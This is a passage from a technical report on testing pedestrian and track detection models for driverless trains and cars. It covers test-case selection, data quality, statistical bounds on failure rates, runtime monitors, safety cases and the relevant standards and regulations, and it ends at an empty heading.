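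The image size probably explains much of the detector's weakness. The camera records 3,848 pixels across a 120-degree view, but Hüger's detector received images reduced to 640 pixels. A person 50 metres away is about 60 pixels tall in the original image and 10 in the reduced one. Alibeigi and colleagues trained YOLOv7, another detector in the YOLO family, on the dataset itself and measured an average precision of about 28% for pedestrians. Average precision cannot exceed the share of people a detector finds at its most permissive setting, so their detector could find at least 28% of them.

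The results could be quite different with a detector good enough for a car. If it missed 5% of people, a frame with 13 people would have about a 49% chance of containing a miss. The order of the frames would then matter much more, and RISC might do better or worse than it did here. Hüger describes the experiment as a demonstration and warns against reading its figures as a measure of the detector's robustness.

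A second measure adds up the scores of the failing frames and divides by 200. It rose from 7.56% to 27.81%, but this is weak support for the procedure because RISC selected the frames for their high scores.

### Pedestrians the detector never saw

Three of the six tags depend on the detector having found at least one person. If it misses everyone in a sharp daytime image, the frame scores zero and RISC does not select it. RISC is therefore least likely to select the frames where the detector fails worst.

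The RISC frames were supposed to be harder, but the detector found 12.7% of the pedestrians in them and only 4.5% in the random set. Hüger attributes this partly to the bias introduced by selecting frames in which the detector had already found at least one person. He also acknowledges that tags from a detector can share its blind spots.

A team could reduce the problem by tagging the frames with a larger detector than the one under test. Both detectors may still miss the same person, so the team should also label a random sample of the frames that scored zero.

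### Missing night and glare

The number of frames from each slice shows where the selection went:

| Slice | All 1,000 frames | Random 200 | Rule-based 200 | RISC 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden by a vehicle | 122 | 30 | 24 | 122 |
| Small or distant | 249 | 47 | 46 | 166 |
| Dense crowd | 26 | 4 | 7 | 25 |
| Motion blur | 100 | 19 | 23 | 21 |
| Night | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Glare | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

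RISC selected every frame tagged for a hidden pedestrian and all but one of the crowd frames. It also selected both night frames but none of the three glare frames, while the simple rule selected all five. A frame with glare alone scores 0.11, and at least 249 frames score 0.15 or more because they contain a small pedestrian. Since only 200 frames could be selected, a frame with glare alone could not be among them.

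Hüger gave glare and blur low weights partly because they were uncommon among the 1,000 frames. This is circular, because a condition that is rare in the pool gets a low weight, isn't selected, and stays untested. Exposure is supposed to describe the ODD, but the recordings may contain little glare just because of when the cars were driving. The weights are also inconsistent, since night was rarer than glare but kept a weight of 0.19.

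The night count is suspiciously low. Alibeigi and colleagues report that almost 20,000 of the dataset's 100,000 frames show night scenes, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200, but the brightness rule found two. Either the 1,000 frames were an unusual selection, or the rule missed nearly all the night scenes, perhaps because street lamps and the camera's processing made them too bright. The dataset gives the sun's angle above the horizon for every frame, so checking this would take minutes.

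This matters because the last step of RISC is to report which slices have too little data. Hüger does so, and states that the results are not comprehensive evidence for conditions such as night and glare. That is better than publishing the 98.5% alone, but the statement is only as accurate as the tags. If the rule missed 200 night frames in the data, the correct response would be to fix the rule rather than record more night driving. The procedure also sets no minimum number of frames for adequate coverage, so two teams could disagree about whether the same data is sufficient.

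### What each procedure needs, finds and leaves out

| | Defect-based process | RISC |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | A labelled test set, metrics with targets, and a way to obtain new images | A pool of recordings, a list of slices with weights, and a way to tag frames |
| Finds | Conditions missing from the test set that are hard for the model | Frames in the pool that match known dangers |
| Leaves out | Whether an addition is realistic or important, and conditions that nobody listed | Conditions missing from the pool, and people whom the tagging detector never saw |

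RISC takes less work for a team with a large archive, because people only have to label the frames it selects. In the experiment, that would be 200 frames instead of 1,000. The defect-based process is more useful when the archive has no images of a condition, because it leads to new ones.

No selection method can make up for missing recordings. *Data selection method for assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Trinh, Anwar and Mercelis, 2024) describes choosing videos to match a mix of conditions set by experts, instead of looking for failures. In one test, the method kept 40% of the collection and aimed for 35% tunnel driving in that selection. Tunnels made up only 0.32% of the original footage, so keeping all the tunnel footage would have raised its share to just 0.8%. The selection contained 0.35%.

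Like the fog test, the RISC experiment does not show that the failures would have hurt anyone. Hüger counts a missed pedestrian on a distant pavement the same as one in front of the car. His weights include severity for the slice as a whole, but not for each missed pedestrian.

The two procedures combine quite well because the gaps that RISC reports can become requests for new data in the defect-based process. Hüger already suggests adding quotas for each slice and random controls. For example, a railway team that can label 1,000 frames from its archive could list six dangerous conditions and reserve 50 frames for each. Where possible, it could tag frames by condition using the time, the sun's angle and weather records instead of the detector. If the archive held only two frames of fog at night, the team would request new recordings for the other 48 or, failing that, synthetic images.

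That would take up to 300 labels. The team could use another 500 on the highest-ranked frames and the last 200 on a random sample of the frames that scored zero. If the model had overlooked a person in 5% of the zero-score frames, the sample would contain about ten such cases, none of which the ranking would have found.

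## Data quality and what a measured failure rate can show

The detector failed on 98.5% of the frames that RISC chose, but a team cannot infer from this how often it would fail on the road. To estimate that, the team needs a test set with correct labels, images independent of the training data, enough cases of each condition, and known proportions between the conditions.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series of standards includes measures for all of these, listed in *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2024). According to *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026), the series defines data quality as meeting an organisation's requirements for a specific context. A test set in which half the scenes are foggy can therefore be very good for finding weaknesses but poor for estimating an average failure rate.

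Most of the measures are ratios that divide the number of items meeting a requirement by the number it applies to. According to *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026), companies hardly use them, because the standards don't specify how to decide whether an item meets the requirement. The table shows what Jung and colleagues think each measure needs.

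| The test set needs | Closest measure in ISO/IEC 5259 | Input required |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Semantic data accuracy | Reference data with the true values |
| Independence from the training data | Sample independency | A method for comparing samples |
| Enough cases of each condition | Category size effectiveness | Expert judgement |
| Known proportions | Representativeness ratio | Expert judgement |

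### Wrong labels

Label accuracy is the share of labels that are correct. Suppose each label records whether a person is on the track, 2% of the labels are wrong, and the model is wrong on 1% of the images. If these errors are independent, the model's output differs from the label on about 3% of the images (0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02). About two-thirds of the model's apparent errors are actually label errors.

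Yonchev's *Finding and Managing Anomalies* shows labelling errors in RailSem19. Some labels cover only part of a track, some mark rail lines as rail track, and some consist of a single pixel. The article comes from a software vendor and gives no error rate, but partial labels are still worrying for a train. If a label leaves out the farthest 10 of 100 track pixels, a model that finds all 100 has an IoU of 90%, while a model that misses exactly those 10 scores 100%.

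Software can easily check that every label is a permitted class, but the check would miss a bush labelled as a person. Jung and colleagues tested a similar check on a table of hospital data by replacing half of the values in each text column with other values from the same column. Their score for permitted values fell by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a score based on a language model's judgement of whether each value was true fell by 0.57.

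*Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) is a set of guidelines for such datasets by engineers from SNCF, Thales, Safran and Continental. They note that teams commonly check only the labels of images on which the model did worst. This removes false failures but leaves false successes. If the annotators and the model all overlook the same person in fog, the image counts as a success and nobody checks its labels. Cappi and colleagues recommend that experts check a representative sample of the labels. Labels for weather and light also need checking, since errors in them distorted the weak slices described earlier.

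### Leaks from the training data

If the test set contains images that the model learned from, or near copies of them, the model's score will be too good. Engineers call this data leakage. A simple measure of it is the share of test images from journeys that also supplied training images, which should be zero.

Suppose a team records video from a train and randomly assigns 80% of the frames to training and 20% to testing. About 4% of the test frames (0.2 × 0.2) have both of their neighbours in the test set. The other 96% have a near copy in the training data, since the train hardly moves between frames. If the model misses 2% of people in near copies and 8% in new images, the test will show a miss rate of about 2.2%.

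Splitting the data by journey prevents this. Cappi and colleagues also recommend keeping altered versions of training images, such as those with added fog, in the training set. Journeys on one line still share tunnels and signals, which is acceptable if the model will be used only on that line. If the model is meant for a whole network, the team should keep some entire lines out of training.

A test set can also lose its independence through repeated use. Suppose 20 versions of a model each miss 3% of people, and a team tests every version on the same 1,000 people. If the versions' errors are independent, the lowest measured miss rate will typically be about 2%, by luck. Cappi and colleagues recommend keeping the test set secret until the team has fully validated the model.

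### Numbers and proportions

The number of independent cases in each condition determines what a team can learn about that condition. The two night frames in the RISC selection, for instance, are far too few to estimate a failure rate at night.

Proportions matter when the team combines results from different conditions into one figure. Cappi and colleagues call a sample representative if key characteristics occur in it about as often as in the population. For a test, this is the population about which the team wants to draw conclusions, which ISO/IEC's final draft calls the target population. For a train, it is everything the camera will record in service.

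Balance is a different property that describes how evenly a dataset divides between categories. According to Jung and colleagues, software can calculate the standard's balance measures for images from the data alone. A test set with equal numbers of clear and foggy images is perfectly balanced. But if fog makes up 2% of operation, the set is also very unrepresentative, because 48% of its images would have to change from foggy to clear to match operating conditions.

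Summary statistics of the reference population are often enough to check whether a dataset is representative (*Data Quality Assessment*, 2024), so a railway team could compare its images with weather records and the timetable. The result can become outdated, however. Reis and colleagues mention new types of vehicle as one reason old road data gradually loses relevance.

### Must test cases follow the frequencies of operation?

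Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that a single failure of a neural network proves little, because some wrong answers are inevitable and nobody can correct them individually the way a programmer corrects a faulty line of code. Wiesbrock focuses instead on how often the model fails, which depends on where people use it.

Wiesbrock gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94%, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the right figure for photographs of cats and dogs there is 90.7%. Both testers counted correctly, but their test sets did not match the proportions that the customer cares about.

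Combinatorial selection has the same problem, because it chooses combinations without regard to how often they occur. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, tested this on an object detector. As they moved from covering pairs of properties to triples and then groups of four, the test data reflected the training data less and less. They conclude that such testing cannot reproduce the developer's quality figures.

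In a second experiment, they used a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians, for which the developer's accuracy figure was about 95.5%. Selecting the attributes uniformly gave a clearly different accuracy. Matching the frequency of each attribute brought the result closer to the developer's figure, and modelling the links between attributes brought it closer still. This is fair evidence that proportions affect the result, but they drew all the test sets from the training data and judged each selection by how well it reproduced the developer's figure. If that data had contained no fog, even a selection that reproduced the figure perfectly would not have shown how the network performs in fog.

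Sahu and Carlan's defect-based testing is designed to find failures, so a high failure rate means the search worked. It can show where a model fails, whereas Wiesbrock wants to know how often it fails in service. His point about single failures also applies less to a pattern of failures under one condition. A team can't fix a single missed stop sign, but it can respond to a tenfold rise in misses under snow by collecting more snowy images or excluding snow from the ODD.

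### A probability model of a railway

To define the right proportions, Wiesbrock uses a "probabilistically extended ontology". An ontology is a formal description of the things that can occur in a domain, with their properties and relations. The extension adds how often they occur. For a train, building one takes four steps:

1. List the things that can occur and divide their properties into classes. Weather includes rainfall, visibility, wind and the position of the sun. A track is urban, regional, freight or high-speed, and has three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction.
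2. Assign overall frequencies to each property. Every season gets 25%, for instance, and in Wiesbrock's example urban lines get 10% and freight lines 40%.
3. State how the properties depend on each other. Snow does not fall in warm weather, temperature peaks around midday, and high-speed lines have gentler curves.
4. Have software calculate the frequency of each combination and draw test cases accordingly. It then turns classes into numbers, such as "fast" into 87 km/h, so that a simulator can produce the scene.

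The advantage is that nobody has to enter the frequency of every combination by hand. Suppose it snows 5% of the time and is warm 60% of the time. If the two were independent, 3% of the test cases would show snow in warm weather, which is three-fifths of all the snow cases. Ruling that combination out while keeping the overall frequencies leaves only one solution:

| | Cold | Warm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
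| Snow | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| No snow | 35% | 60% | 95% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

Many joint distributions fit a looser link, such as the one between temperature and time of day. The software solves an optimal transport problem to pick the one that keeps each variable's overall frequencies and puts as much probability as possible near a curve that the engineer specifies. A noise setting then weakens the link, so that fog can occasionally occur even when the sun is high.

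Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the classes until the model is about equally likely to fail on every case within a class. The class "person in fog" breaks this rule if it includes people at both 5 and 200 metres. He concedes that a team can hardly divide classes this way systematically, but argues that a rough model of the frequencies is better than none.

The example is weakest in how it models moving vehicles, which is also the part that matters most for safety. Weather services and railway institutes can supply figures for rain and curves, but Wiesbrock gives the vehicles uniform distributions and ignores links between them, such as cars slowing down before a crossing. A real model would also have to estimate how often people step onto the track, and good figures for that may not exist. A research project has used a rudimentary model of this kind to generate tests for a railway object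 detector. A detailed trial on a specific AI system and a comparison with conventional methods are still to come.

### When to stop testing

Once the test cases follow the frequencies of operation, standard statistics can determine how many the team needs. Wiesbrock gives two formulas. The first is for estimating a failure rate to within a margin d:

n ≥ (z / d)² × p̂

Here p̂ is the observed failure rate, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an observed rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, n is 9,604.

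The second is for deciding whether to accept a model. The team sets p₀, the highest acceptable failure rate, and expects the true rate p to be lower, for example half of p₀:

n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

z₁ depends on the risk of rejecting a model whose failure rate really is p, and z₂ on the risk of accepting one whose rate is p₀. Suppose p₀ is 1%, p is 0.5%, and the team allows a 20% risk of the first mistake (z₁ = 0.842) and a 5% risk of the second (z₂ = 1.645). It then needs about 1,990 test cases and can accept the model if no more than 12 fail.

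Checking a claim precisely takes more tests. Wiesbrock and Großmann need 9,326 tests to confirm a claimed failure rate of 5% to within a tenth of its value, with a 20% risk of wrongly accepting the claim and a 20% risk of wrongly rejecting it. At most 513 of these tests may fail.

The number of test cases required soon becomes impractical for safety claims. Wiesbrock mentions a system that detects 99.9999% of people on the tracks. With the same risks as in the 1,990-case example, the second formula requires about 20 million test cases to support that claim, each with a person on the track. He recommends generating the tests in simulation, but this measures the failure rate on simulated images, which can differ greatly from the rate on real ones.

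### Reweighting a test set that is half fog

A team can look for failures on purpose and still estimate how often they occur in service. Suppose a model fails on 1% of clear images and 10% of foggy ones, and fog makes up 2% of operation. The team tests the model on 500 clear and 500 foggy images. It fails on 5 clear images and 50 foggy ones, so the raw failure rate is 5.5%.

To convert this into a rate for service, the team multiplies the failure rate in each condition by that condition's share of operation and adds the results:

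0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% = 1.18%

Reliability engineers call the list of conditions and their shares an operational profile. Wiesbrock describes the same correction for existing test sets, including combinatorial ones, so he objects to combinatorial selection only when it uses no information about frequencies.

The deliberately unbalanced set measures the fog failure rate much more precisely. A representative set of 1,000 images would contain about 20 foggy ones, and the standard error of the fog failure rate would be 6.7 percentage points. With the 500 foggy images in the unbalanced set, it is 1.3 points. The overall failure rate is slightly less precise, with a standard error of 0.44 points instead of 0.34.

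A team that cares only about the overall failure rate would allocate its images differently. Wiesbrock and Großmann suggest Neyman allocation, which makes the number of images in each condition proportional to its share of operation times √(failure rate × success rate). Fog would then appear in 58 of 1,000 images. Their printed formula leaves out the square root, which would give 156. Either number is probably too low if the train is most likely to hit someone in fog.

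A model's overall failure rate can meet a requirement even when its failure rate in one condition does not. Wiesbrock gives the example of a person detector that may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin, yet its average miss rate is about the permitted rate. He concludes that the detector must meet the requirement separately for each group. By the same reasoning, it must also meet the requirement in fog.

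### What reweighting needs

The team must know how often each condition occurs. If fog makes up 5% of operation instead of 2%, the rate in the example rises from 1.18% to 1.45%. The shares must also be counted in the same unit as the failure rate. For a miss rate per person, the team needs the share of people the train encounters in fog, which may differ from the share of hours with fog.

The images must also be a random sample within each condition. Suppose the team's fog images all show dense fog, and the model fails on 40% of them. Reweighting would then give 1.78%, which is too high if most of the fog on the route is light. For the same reason, a team can't simply reweight the RISC frames by condition, because the procedure was more likely to select some frames than others within the same condition.

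Reweighting also can't correct for a condition that has no test images. If fog at night makes up 0.5% of operation and the test set contains none, the overall failure rate could be up to about 0.5 percentage points higher than the calculated rate. Combinatorial test sets have many such gaps. The 64 images that can cover every pair of 20 conditions leave out nearly all of the 3.5 billion full combinations, so the team can reweight only by broad conditions such as fog and must assume that the images within each condition are typical.

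### What no failures in 300 images means

Suppose a model passes every test in a condition. Its true failure rate p may still be above zero. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the model passes on 300 foggy images, the team can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 1% of such images. One failure among the 300 would raise this limit to about 1.6%.

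Cappi and colleagues give a more general bound that also works when there are failures:

p ≤ p̂ + √((2p̂ / n) × ln(1/δ)) + (2/n) × ln(1/δ)

where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With no failures, it gives about 6/n, or 2% for 300 images, so it is looser than the 3/n rule. For the model that failed on 50 of 500 foggy images, it gives a limit of 14.7%.

The number of test images needed grows with the number of conditions. To show a failure rate below 1% in each of 50 conditions, a team needs 300 images per condition without a failure, or 15,000 in total. Each of these 50 claims has a 5% risk of being wrong. To keep the risk that any of them is wrong below 5%, the team would need about 690 images per condition, or 34,500 in total. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% would require ten times as many.

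The model's true failure rate would also have to be far below the limit. A model that fails on 0.5% of images has only a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests in a single condition. A model would need a true failure rate of about 0.0007% to have a 90% chance of passing all 15,000. Allowing a few failures per condition is more realistic, but it requires more images.

A team can reduce the amount of testing needed by setting strict limits on the failure rate only where a failure would be dangerous. Wiesbrock suggests deriving these limits from a risk analysis that estimates how many people will be on the tracks. Suppose 20 people a year step in front of the trains on a line, and the operator will accept one missed person in 100 years. The model may then miss at most one person in 2,000, or 0.05%. To show that it meets this limit, the team would need to test it on about 6,000 independent encounters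 without a miss.

### Successive video frames are not independent

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent. At ten frames per second, a camera records 300 frames in 30 seconds, during which a train at 60 km/h travels 500 metres. All 300 frames might show the same fog bank and the same person, in which case each success after the first adds little evidence.

Statisticians estimate how many independent tests such a sample is worth with the formula

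effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of frames from each journey, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames from the same journey. If the 300 frames come from ten journeys and ρ is 0.5, the effective number is about 19. The upper limit on the failure rate is then roughly 14% instead of 1%. If ρ is 1, meaning that the model always passes or fails on a whole journey, there are only ten tests and the limit is 26%.

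A team that counts each journey as one test doesn't need to estimate ρ. But journeys on the same foggy morning may pass through the same fog, so a cautious team would count foggy days instead. Recording 300 foggy days on a line that has 30 a year would take ten years, unless the team also recorded on other lines.

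## How critical-case tests enter a safety argument

Even a carefully measured failure rate describes only one component in the conditions that the team tested. An operator who wants to run a driverless train must also show that the brakes, the other sensors and the staff's procedures are good enough, and that together they protect people. Engineers set this out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) cites the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, which requires that others can audit the argument and that its assumptions are explicit.

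Safety engineers often draw the argument as a tree of claims. One branch for a driverless train might run as follows, with each claim supporting the one above it:

1. The train is acceptably safe on this line.
2. It stops for people and dangerous objects on the track whenever it physically can.
3. Obstacle detection works on at least 99% of the occasions when the train needs it.
4. The track segmentation model finds the train's own track far enough ahead in every condition in the operational design domain (ODD).

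Tests of the track model are evidence for the last claim only. A perfect track mask is no use if the person detector misses the person, or if the brakes are weaker than the team assumed. And the claim about the track model needs more than a good test score, because it depends on five premises:

- The ODD description names the conditions that matter.
- The test set covers those conditions.
- The search for weaknesses has found the important ones.
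- In each condition, the model meets a target that follows from the system's safety goals.
- The team has fixed the remaining weaknesses, excluded them from the ODD, or can catch them in operation.

An independent assessor will look for the weakest of these.

### The list of conditions and the test set

No team can prove that its list of conditions is complete. The railway test set had 99.71% pair coverage but no fog, because nobody had listed fog as a condition, and an assessor can always think of another missing condition.

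A safety case should claim a careful search for harmful conditions rather than a complete list of them. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes safe.trAIn, a government-funded German research project on a driverless regional train. The project defended its operational design domain (ODD) by its process, using several kinds of evidence that the description was sufficiently complete and consistent. Schnitzer and colleagues, who worked on the same train, also require a search for unlisted harmful conditions, which they call counterfactual analysis. This shows that competent people looked carefully, but they may still have missed something, so the safety case also needs a procedure for adding conditions after the train enters service.

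Another objection to the test set is that a condition counts as covered even if its only example is easy. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the coverage of a set of scenarios from the completeness of each description. A scenario described only as "fog at night" adds to coverage, but nobody can reproduce the test or judge how hard it was without knowing the visibility and the distance to the nearest person.

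Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, favour dividing the ODD into many small parts called micro-ODDs. One might be "person beside a straight track, light fog, dusk". For each part, the team confirms that the training data represent it and that the model performs well in it. The team could also write down the behaviour it requires there. An assessor can then trace a requirement to the images that test it, whereas tracing it to the millions of numbers inside a network is practically impossible.

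Testing each micro-ODD separately requires a lot of data. At 300 images each, 200 micro-ODDs would need 60,000 images, so the team would have to merge those in which an error could do little harm.

### Whether the search has found enough

If a search finds no further weaknesses, there may be none, or the search may have been poor. Zeller and Schnitzer list "unreliability in corner cases" among the problems that safe.trAIn did not resolve, because solving it requires a method for identifying the corner cases of a given ODD.

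A team can at least test how well its search finds weaknesses. For example, it could train a copy of the model without snow images and see whether colleagues who don't know this find the weakness.

It could also have two groups search independently. Suppose one finds ten weak slices and the other finds eight, with four in common. If all weaknesses were equally easy to find, the estimated total would be 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The groups have found 14 between them, so about six would remain. The true number is probably higher, since both groups tend to find the obvious weaknesses first. An assessor would learn more from these checks than from a statement that the team found nothing else, though neither check proves that the search is complete.

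### A target that follows from the safety goals

Thomas and Conrad give three typical safety goals for a train's perception system. It should recognise dangerous objects in the space the train will pass through, recognise people in that space or close enough for the passing train's suction to endanger them, and avoid unjustified emergency braking. The third goal is needed because a system that reported an obstacle everywhere would meet the first two.

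To turn such goals into a number, European railways use the common safety method, an EU regulation that offers three ways of deciding whether a risk is acceptable:

- **Follow an accepted code of practice.** None exists for safety-critical learned models.
- **Compare with a similar system.** Existing driverless metros run in protected environments, so they are not similar enough to a regional train in the open.
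- **Estimate the risk explicitly,** from how often dangerous events occur and how severe they are.

Human drivers are a difficult benchmark because their performance is hard to quantify. Assuming that a driver makes one error in 1,000 hours leads to demanding targets. Yet Thomas and Conrad cite a 2024 study in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, because they have little chance to see an obstacle and react in time. That figure depends on braking distances as well as eyesight, so a team can't convert it directly into a permitted miss rate.

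safe.trAIn settled on a 1% probability of failure on demand, meaning that obstacle detection may fail on at most one in 100 occasions when the train needs it. This is where the claim of 99% in the example comes from.

The difficulty is that nobody knows what mIoU corresponds to 1%. For the track model, Schnitzer and colleagues require

PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i

where PI is a performance metric such as mIoU, Dᵢ is the test data for one condition in the ODD, and vᵢ is the threshold for that condition. Requiring a pass in every condition prevents good results in sunshine from hiding bad ones in fog. But Schnitzer and colleagues give no values for vᵢ. They leave these to a panel of safety, AI and railway experts, and warn that fixed thresholds for one component can create false confidence in the whole system.

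A team can make the judgement easier to check by using a metric closer to the claim, such as the share of encounters in which the mask includes the track at the stopping distance for long enough to act on. It can then divide the permitted 1% among the components, for example by allowing the person detector to fail on 0.5% of encounters, the decision software on 0.2% and the track model on 0.3%. Experts still have to choose the shares, but an assessor can check that they add up to 1%.

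### What to do about a model that is weak in fog

The last premise, that the team has dealt with the remaining weaknesses, is easiest to examine with an example. Sahu and Carlan's track model lost about 14 points of mIoU in artificial fog. The team would first have to confirm the drop in real fog and locate the errors in the image. Suppose it learns that, in 100-metre visibility, the model finds the track reliably only up to 60 metres ahead.

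The team can **retrain the model** with foggy images added to the training data. This may help with rails that are faint in the image, but not with rails that the camera did not record. Retraining may also make the model worse in other conditions, so the team must repeat the tests for all of them. safe.trAIn designed an automated pipeline that can rerun many of its checks, though experts have to judge some of the results.

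**Slow the train.** If the system takes 2 seconds to react and the train brakes at 0.8 m/s², its stopping distance at speed v is

2v + v² / (2 × 0.8)

This comes to 60 metres at 8.3 metres per second, or 30 km/h. A speed limit is probably the quickest remedy because it doesn't require changing the model. But the train must detect the fog early enough to slow down, and it still can't stop in time for someone who steps out 20 metres ahead.

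The operator could restrict operation by excluding visibility below 200 metres from the operational design domain (ODD). Fog will still occur, so the safety case must show that a person or system will detect it and that a train already on the line can reach a safe place to stop. The team also has to test below this limit, because if the visibility sensor can read up to 50 metres too high, a train may run when visibility is only 150 metres.

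Developers can add another source of information. Radar works much better than a camera in fog, though its picture is coarser. A map combined with satellite positioning can show where the track runs without any view of it. Thomas and Conrad list several such measures, including pairing a learned component with a conventional one and having dissimilar models vote. They consider such measures necessary for most safety-critical uses, because a learned component alone can reach only low levels of safety integrity.

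But a second source makes mistakes too. In the simulated Munich yard, the locomotive's coarse map made it stop for cubes beside its path. The two sources may also fail together. Suppose the camera model fails on 20% of encounters in fog and the second source on 5%. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1% of encounters, which just meets safe.trAIn's target. If the second source fails only when the camera model does, both fail on 5%.

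The retest should match the remedy. The team can use labelled images to check whether retraining worked, but it has to test the whole system to check whether a train detects fog and slows down in time.

The retest also needs data that was not used in the fix. Suppose the team has recordings from 40 foggy days. It could use 20 to study the weakness and retrain the model, and reserve the other 20 for the retest. If the new model passes on all 20 reserved days, the team can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 14% of foggy days. If the model fails and the team uses those failures to improve it, the 20 days become development data, and the next retest needs recordings from other foggy days.

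Twenty days are therefore far too few to show that the retrained model meets a 1% target. A cautious operator would impose the speed limit first, retrain the model, and raise the limit only after many more foggy days without a failure.

### Runtime monitors and what they miss

A speed limit in fog works only if the train can detect the fog. A runtime monitor, like the one for stop signs described earlier, warns when the system should not rely on the model's output. It may check for images unlike the training data, unusual activations, or results that contradict a map. After a warning, the train can slow down, stop or use another sensor.

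Monitors also miss some failures, and the safety case has to account for them. Suppose the track model fails on 20% of foggy images and the monitor flags 90% of those failures. The model then fails without a warning on 2% of all foggy images. Sahu and Carlan suggest using failures that get past the monitor, such as the snowy stop signs that their network still missed, to measure the remaining risk.

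That works for conditions the team has tested. But the monitor's main purpose is to catch conditions nobody thought of, and its detection rate for those is unknown. The team can leave a known condition such as snow out of the data it uses to build the monitor, then check whether the monitor flags snow. Success would be weak evidence that the monitor would also flag smoke or a cracked lens.

False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. At ten images per second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of good images raises 360 false alarms an hour. The train could wait for five flagged images in a row before reacting, which would remove most isolated alarms. But waiting takes about half a second, during which a train at 60 km/h travels 8 metres, and the monitor may make the same mistake on several successive images. Unnecessary emergency braking can also injure passengers, so the safety case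 needs evidence about false alarms as well as misses.

### ISO 21448: known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs because the system is not good enough for the situation, even though nothing is broken. A camera model that misses a pedestrian in fog is a typical example. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a short circuit.

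ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas. The examples here are from a railway, although the standard itself does not cover trains:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Clear daylight, in which the system has passed its tests | Fog, after tests have revealed the weakness |
| **Unknown** | A condition nobody has considered but the system handles well | Smoke beside the track, if nobody has considered it and the model fails |

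The 2022 edition uses "hazardous" rather than "unsafe". The developer must show that both unsafe areas are small enough to leave an acceptable risk. For the track model, fog was unknown and unsafe until Sahu and Carlan noticed that it was missing. The test made it known, and a successful remedy would make it safe. Selecting critical test cases helps make such conditions known, but it helps make them safe only if someone acts on the results.

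The unknown unsafe area is the hardest to measure because nobody can list what is in it, but a random sample of frames from operation gives some indication of its size. Suppose a team labels 1,000 such frames and finds 12 failures, seven of them in weak slices it already knows. The other five suggest that the model fails on about 0.5% of frames for reasons the team has not yet identified.

Sahu and Carlan complain that ISO 21448 requires datasets to approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on how to collect them.

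### ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It describes how to build the safety argument in four phases: choosing the AI approach and designing the system, specifying and collecting the training and test data, analysing the system's safety, and verifying and validating the system. Each phase has to produce evidence, so test data needs its own specification and cannot simply be the data left over from training. But according to Zeller and Schnitzer, the document does not state which AI safety requirements a system must fulfil, so manufacturers still have to justify their own targets.

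AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is more detailed about data. Under AMLAS, developers write requirements for four properties of the data: relevance to the operating domain, completeness, accuracy and balance. They also use separate data sets for training the model and for their own tests, and a third set, which they should not see, is kept for independent verification. Retesting a fix on data from foggy days that the developers have not seen follows the same principle.

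AMLAS provides templates that connect this evidence to a safety claim, but it doesn't specify how many foggy images are enough. Zeller and Schnitzer mention an application of AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system with a very restricted ODD. Even with that restriction, the argument became huge, and it remained unclear whether it was complete and detailed enough.

Railways had no equivalent guidance in 2025. EN 50126 describes the life cycle for developing a safe railway system, and EN 50129 describes the safety case, but neither explains how to develop or test a learned model. EN 50716, the 2023 software standard, covers the difficulties of AI only in an annex and in general terms. Thomas and Conrad expect railways to adapt the approaches of the car and aviation industries in the coming years. Until then, a train manufacturer has to agree with its assessor on what evidence is sufficient.

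### New UN rules for driverless vehicles

Standards guide manufacturers, but governments decide what a vehicle needs for approval. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first international regulation for fully driverless road vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to present a safety case and run a safety management system, which auditors check.

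The forum also considered a companion technical regulation. The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, followed by monitoring after deployment. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said at a meeting in March that the drafts rely particularly on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring.

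Relying on a safety case makes the choice of test cases more important. Instead of just passing a prescribed fog test, a manufacturer has to explain why its own fog tests are sufficient. If it simulates the fog, it must also show that its virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). These requirements do not apply to trains.

### How far the EU AI Act's data duties reach

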